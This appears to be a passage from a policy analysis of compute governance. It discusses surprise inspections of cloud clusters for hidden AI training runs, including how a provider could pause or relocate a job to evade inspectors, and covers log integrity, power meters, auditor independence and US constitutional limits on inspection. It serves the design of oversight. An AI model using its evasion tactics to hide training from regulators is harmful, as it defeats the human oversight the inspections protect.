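Advance notice badly weakens an inspection because a training run is easy to pause. Within minutes, an engineer can save the model's weights, stop the job and start something harmless, then resume training after the inspector has left. If the provider has 100 clusters and knows which 20 the inspector will visit, it can also move the job to one of the other 80.

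Reliable logs can undo most of this. If the inspector can see what ran on a cluster last month, clearing the machines this morning no longer helps the provider, and the chance goes back up to about 36%. She may not need to travel, in which case she could check all 100 clusters. This works only if the provider can't rewrite the logs. One solution is to send a hash of each day's log to an outside body, so that any later change would show. But a hash can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. To check that, the inspector needs something to compare the log with, such as power readings from a meter the provider doesn't control.

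An auditor's independence affects how the sample is chosen and what happens to the findings. Microsoft selected and paid Covington. There is no sign that Covington held anything back, and its findings led Microsoft to act against a customer. But an audit firm that hopes for more work has a reason to describe a serious problem as a minor one. Under DORA, the designated companies pay fees, but the regulators decide who examines them and what the examiners look at.

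In the table, choosing targets and returning often improve the inspector's chances the most. Most of the 100 clusters may be too small, too idle or too new to have done a large training run, and the provider's billing records would show which. If the inspector can rule out 60 of them and visits 20 of the rest, she has about a 76% chance of detection without any extra visits. Billing records are good evidence when the suspect is a customer, but the provider writes them and could leave out a secret job of its own.

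### Lu's constitutional objections

In the United States, a law requiring cloud companies to inspect their customers' workloads could conflict with the Constitution. Lu's argument starts from the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment does not cover a private company that searches its own systems for its own reasons. But if the government gets the company to search on its behalf, courts may treat the company as the government's agent and hold the search to the same standard as a police search.

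Much therefore depends on why the company is looking. Courts have mostly accepted that platforms scan for abuse images for their own business reasons, even though they must report what they find. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would probably have passed for a similar reason, because it covered only training runs that the provider already knew about. A law that made Amazon examine customers' training data would be harder to defend. Amazon doesn't examine that data now and has designed its systems to prevent it, so it could hardly claim to have its own business reasons for doing so.

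Lu accepts that a provider could argue it has a reason to check for harmful uses, since all the large providers already ban them in their terms. But Lu doubts this would be enough to justify detailed monitoring that began only because a new law required it.

US appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has opened. Two have ruled that they do, because the police would learn more than the company had, and two others have allowed the search without one. The same legal question would arise if a classifier flagged suspicious training runs and passed them straight to the government.

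The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypted data to a locked briefcase, which courts protect. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the police from translating a letter they hold lawfully. Others answer that, unlike a foreign language, which anyone can learn, a modern encryption key is impossible to guess. Since 2001, the Supreme Court has given strong protection to the contents of mobile phones and to records of their location, which suggests that it might protect data in the cloud too, though it hasn't decided the point.

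In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that people have no right to privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. By the same reasoning, a customer probably can't object if a provider reports billing records that show how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

Providers could also object on their own behalf under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak. Courts generally allow laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their business, so they would probably allow a duty to report that a customer used 10,000 chips for a month. A duty to report whether a customer's model could be used for cyberattacks is more doubtful, because it calls for an opinion that the provider may have no good way to form.

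Lu's most ambitious claim is that forcing a provider to build a way around its own encryption would also be compelled speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted the company to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way before the court fully resolved it. Lu reasons that encryption expresses a company's views on privacy, and that a backdoor into every customer's data would be far too broad when only a few customers might be doing anything dangerous.

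This is probably the weakest part of the case. Many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that merely performs a function, and several commentators put encryption in a commercial product in the second category. But a general backdoor would be a bad idea even if it were lawful, because a thief who found it could steal the model weights that confidential computing is meant to protect.

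No court seems to have ruled on these questions for AI workloads, so Lu's conclusions are predictions from cases about phones, emails and abuse images. If they are right, the government can freely collect identities, bills and hours of use, but will struggle to get code and data. Lu concedes that this leaves regulators with the information that is easiest to measure, which may not be the best indicator of danger. Lu suggests using technology that proves a customer is complying without revealing anything else, which is still at an early stage.

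Most of these objections protect customers, so they would be little help to Google if a regulator wanted to see records of Google's own training. But a company has some constitutional protection for its own premises and papers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as selling firearms or alcohol. Unless Congress regulated AI data centres closely enough for the courts to apply the same exception, an owner might be entitled to a hearing before an inspection, and could use the delay to pause a secret job. If an order to preserve all logs took effect before the hearing, the owner would lose much of that advantage.
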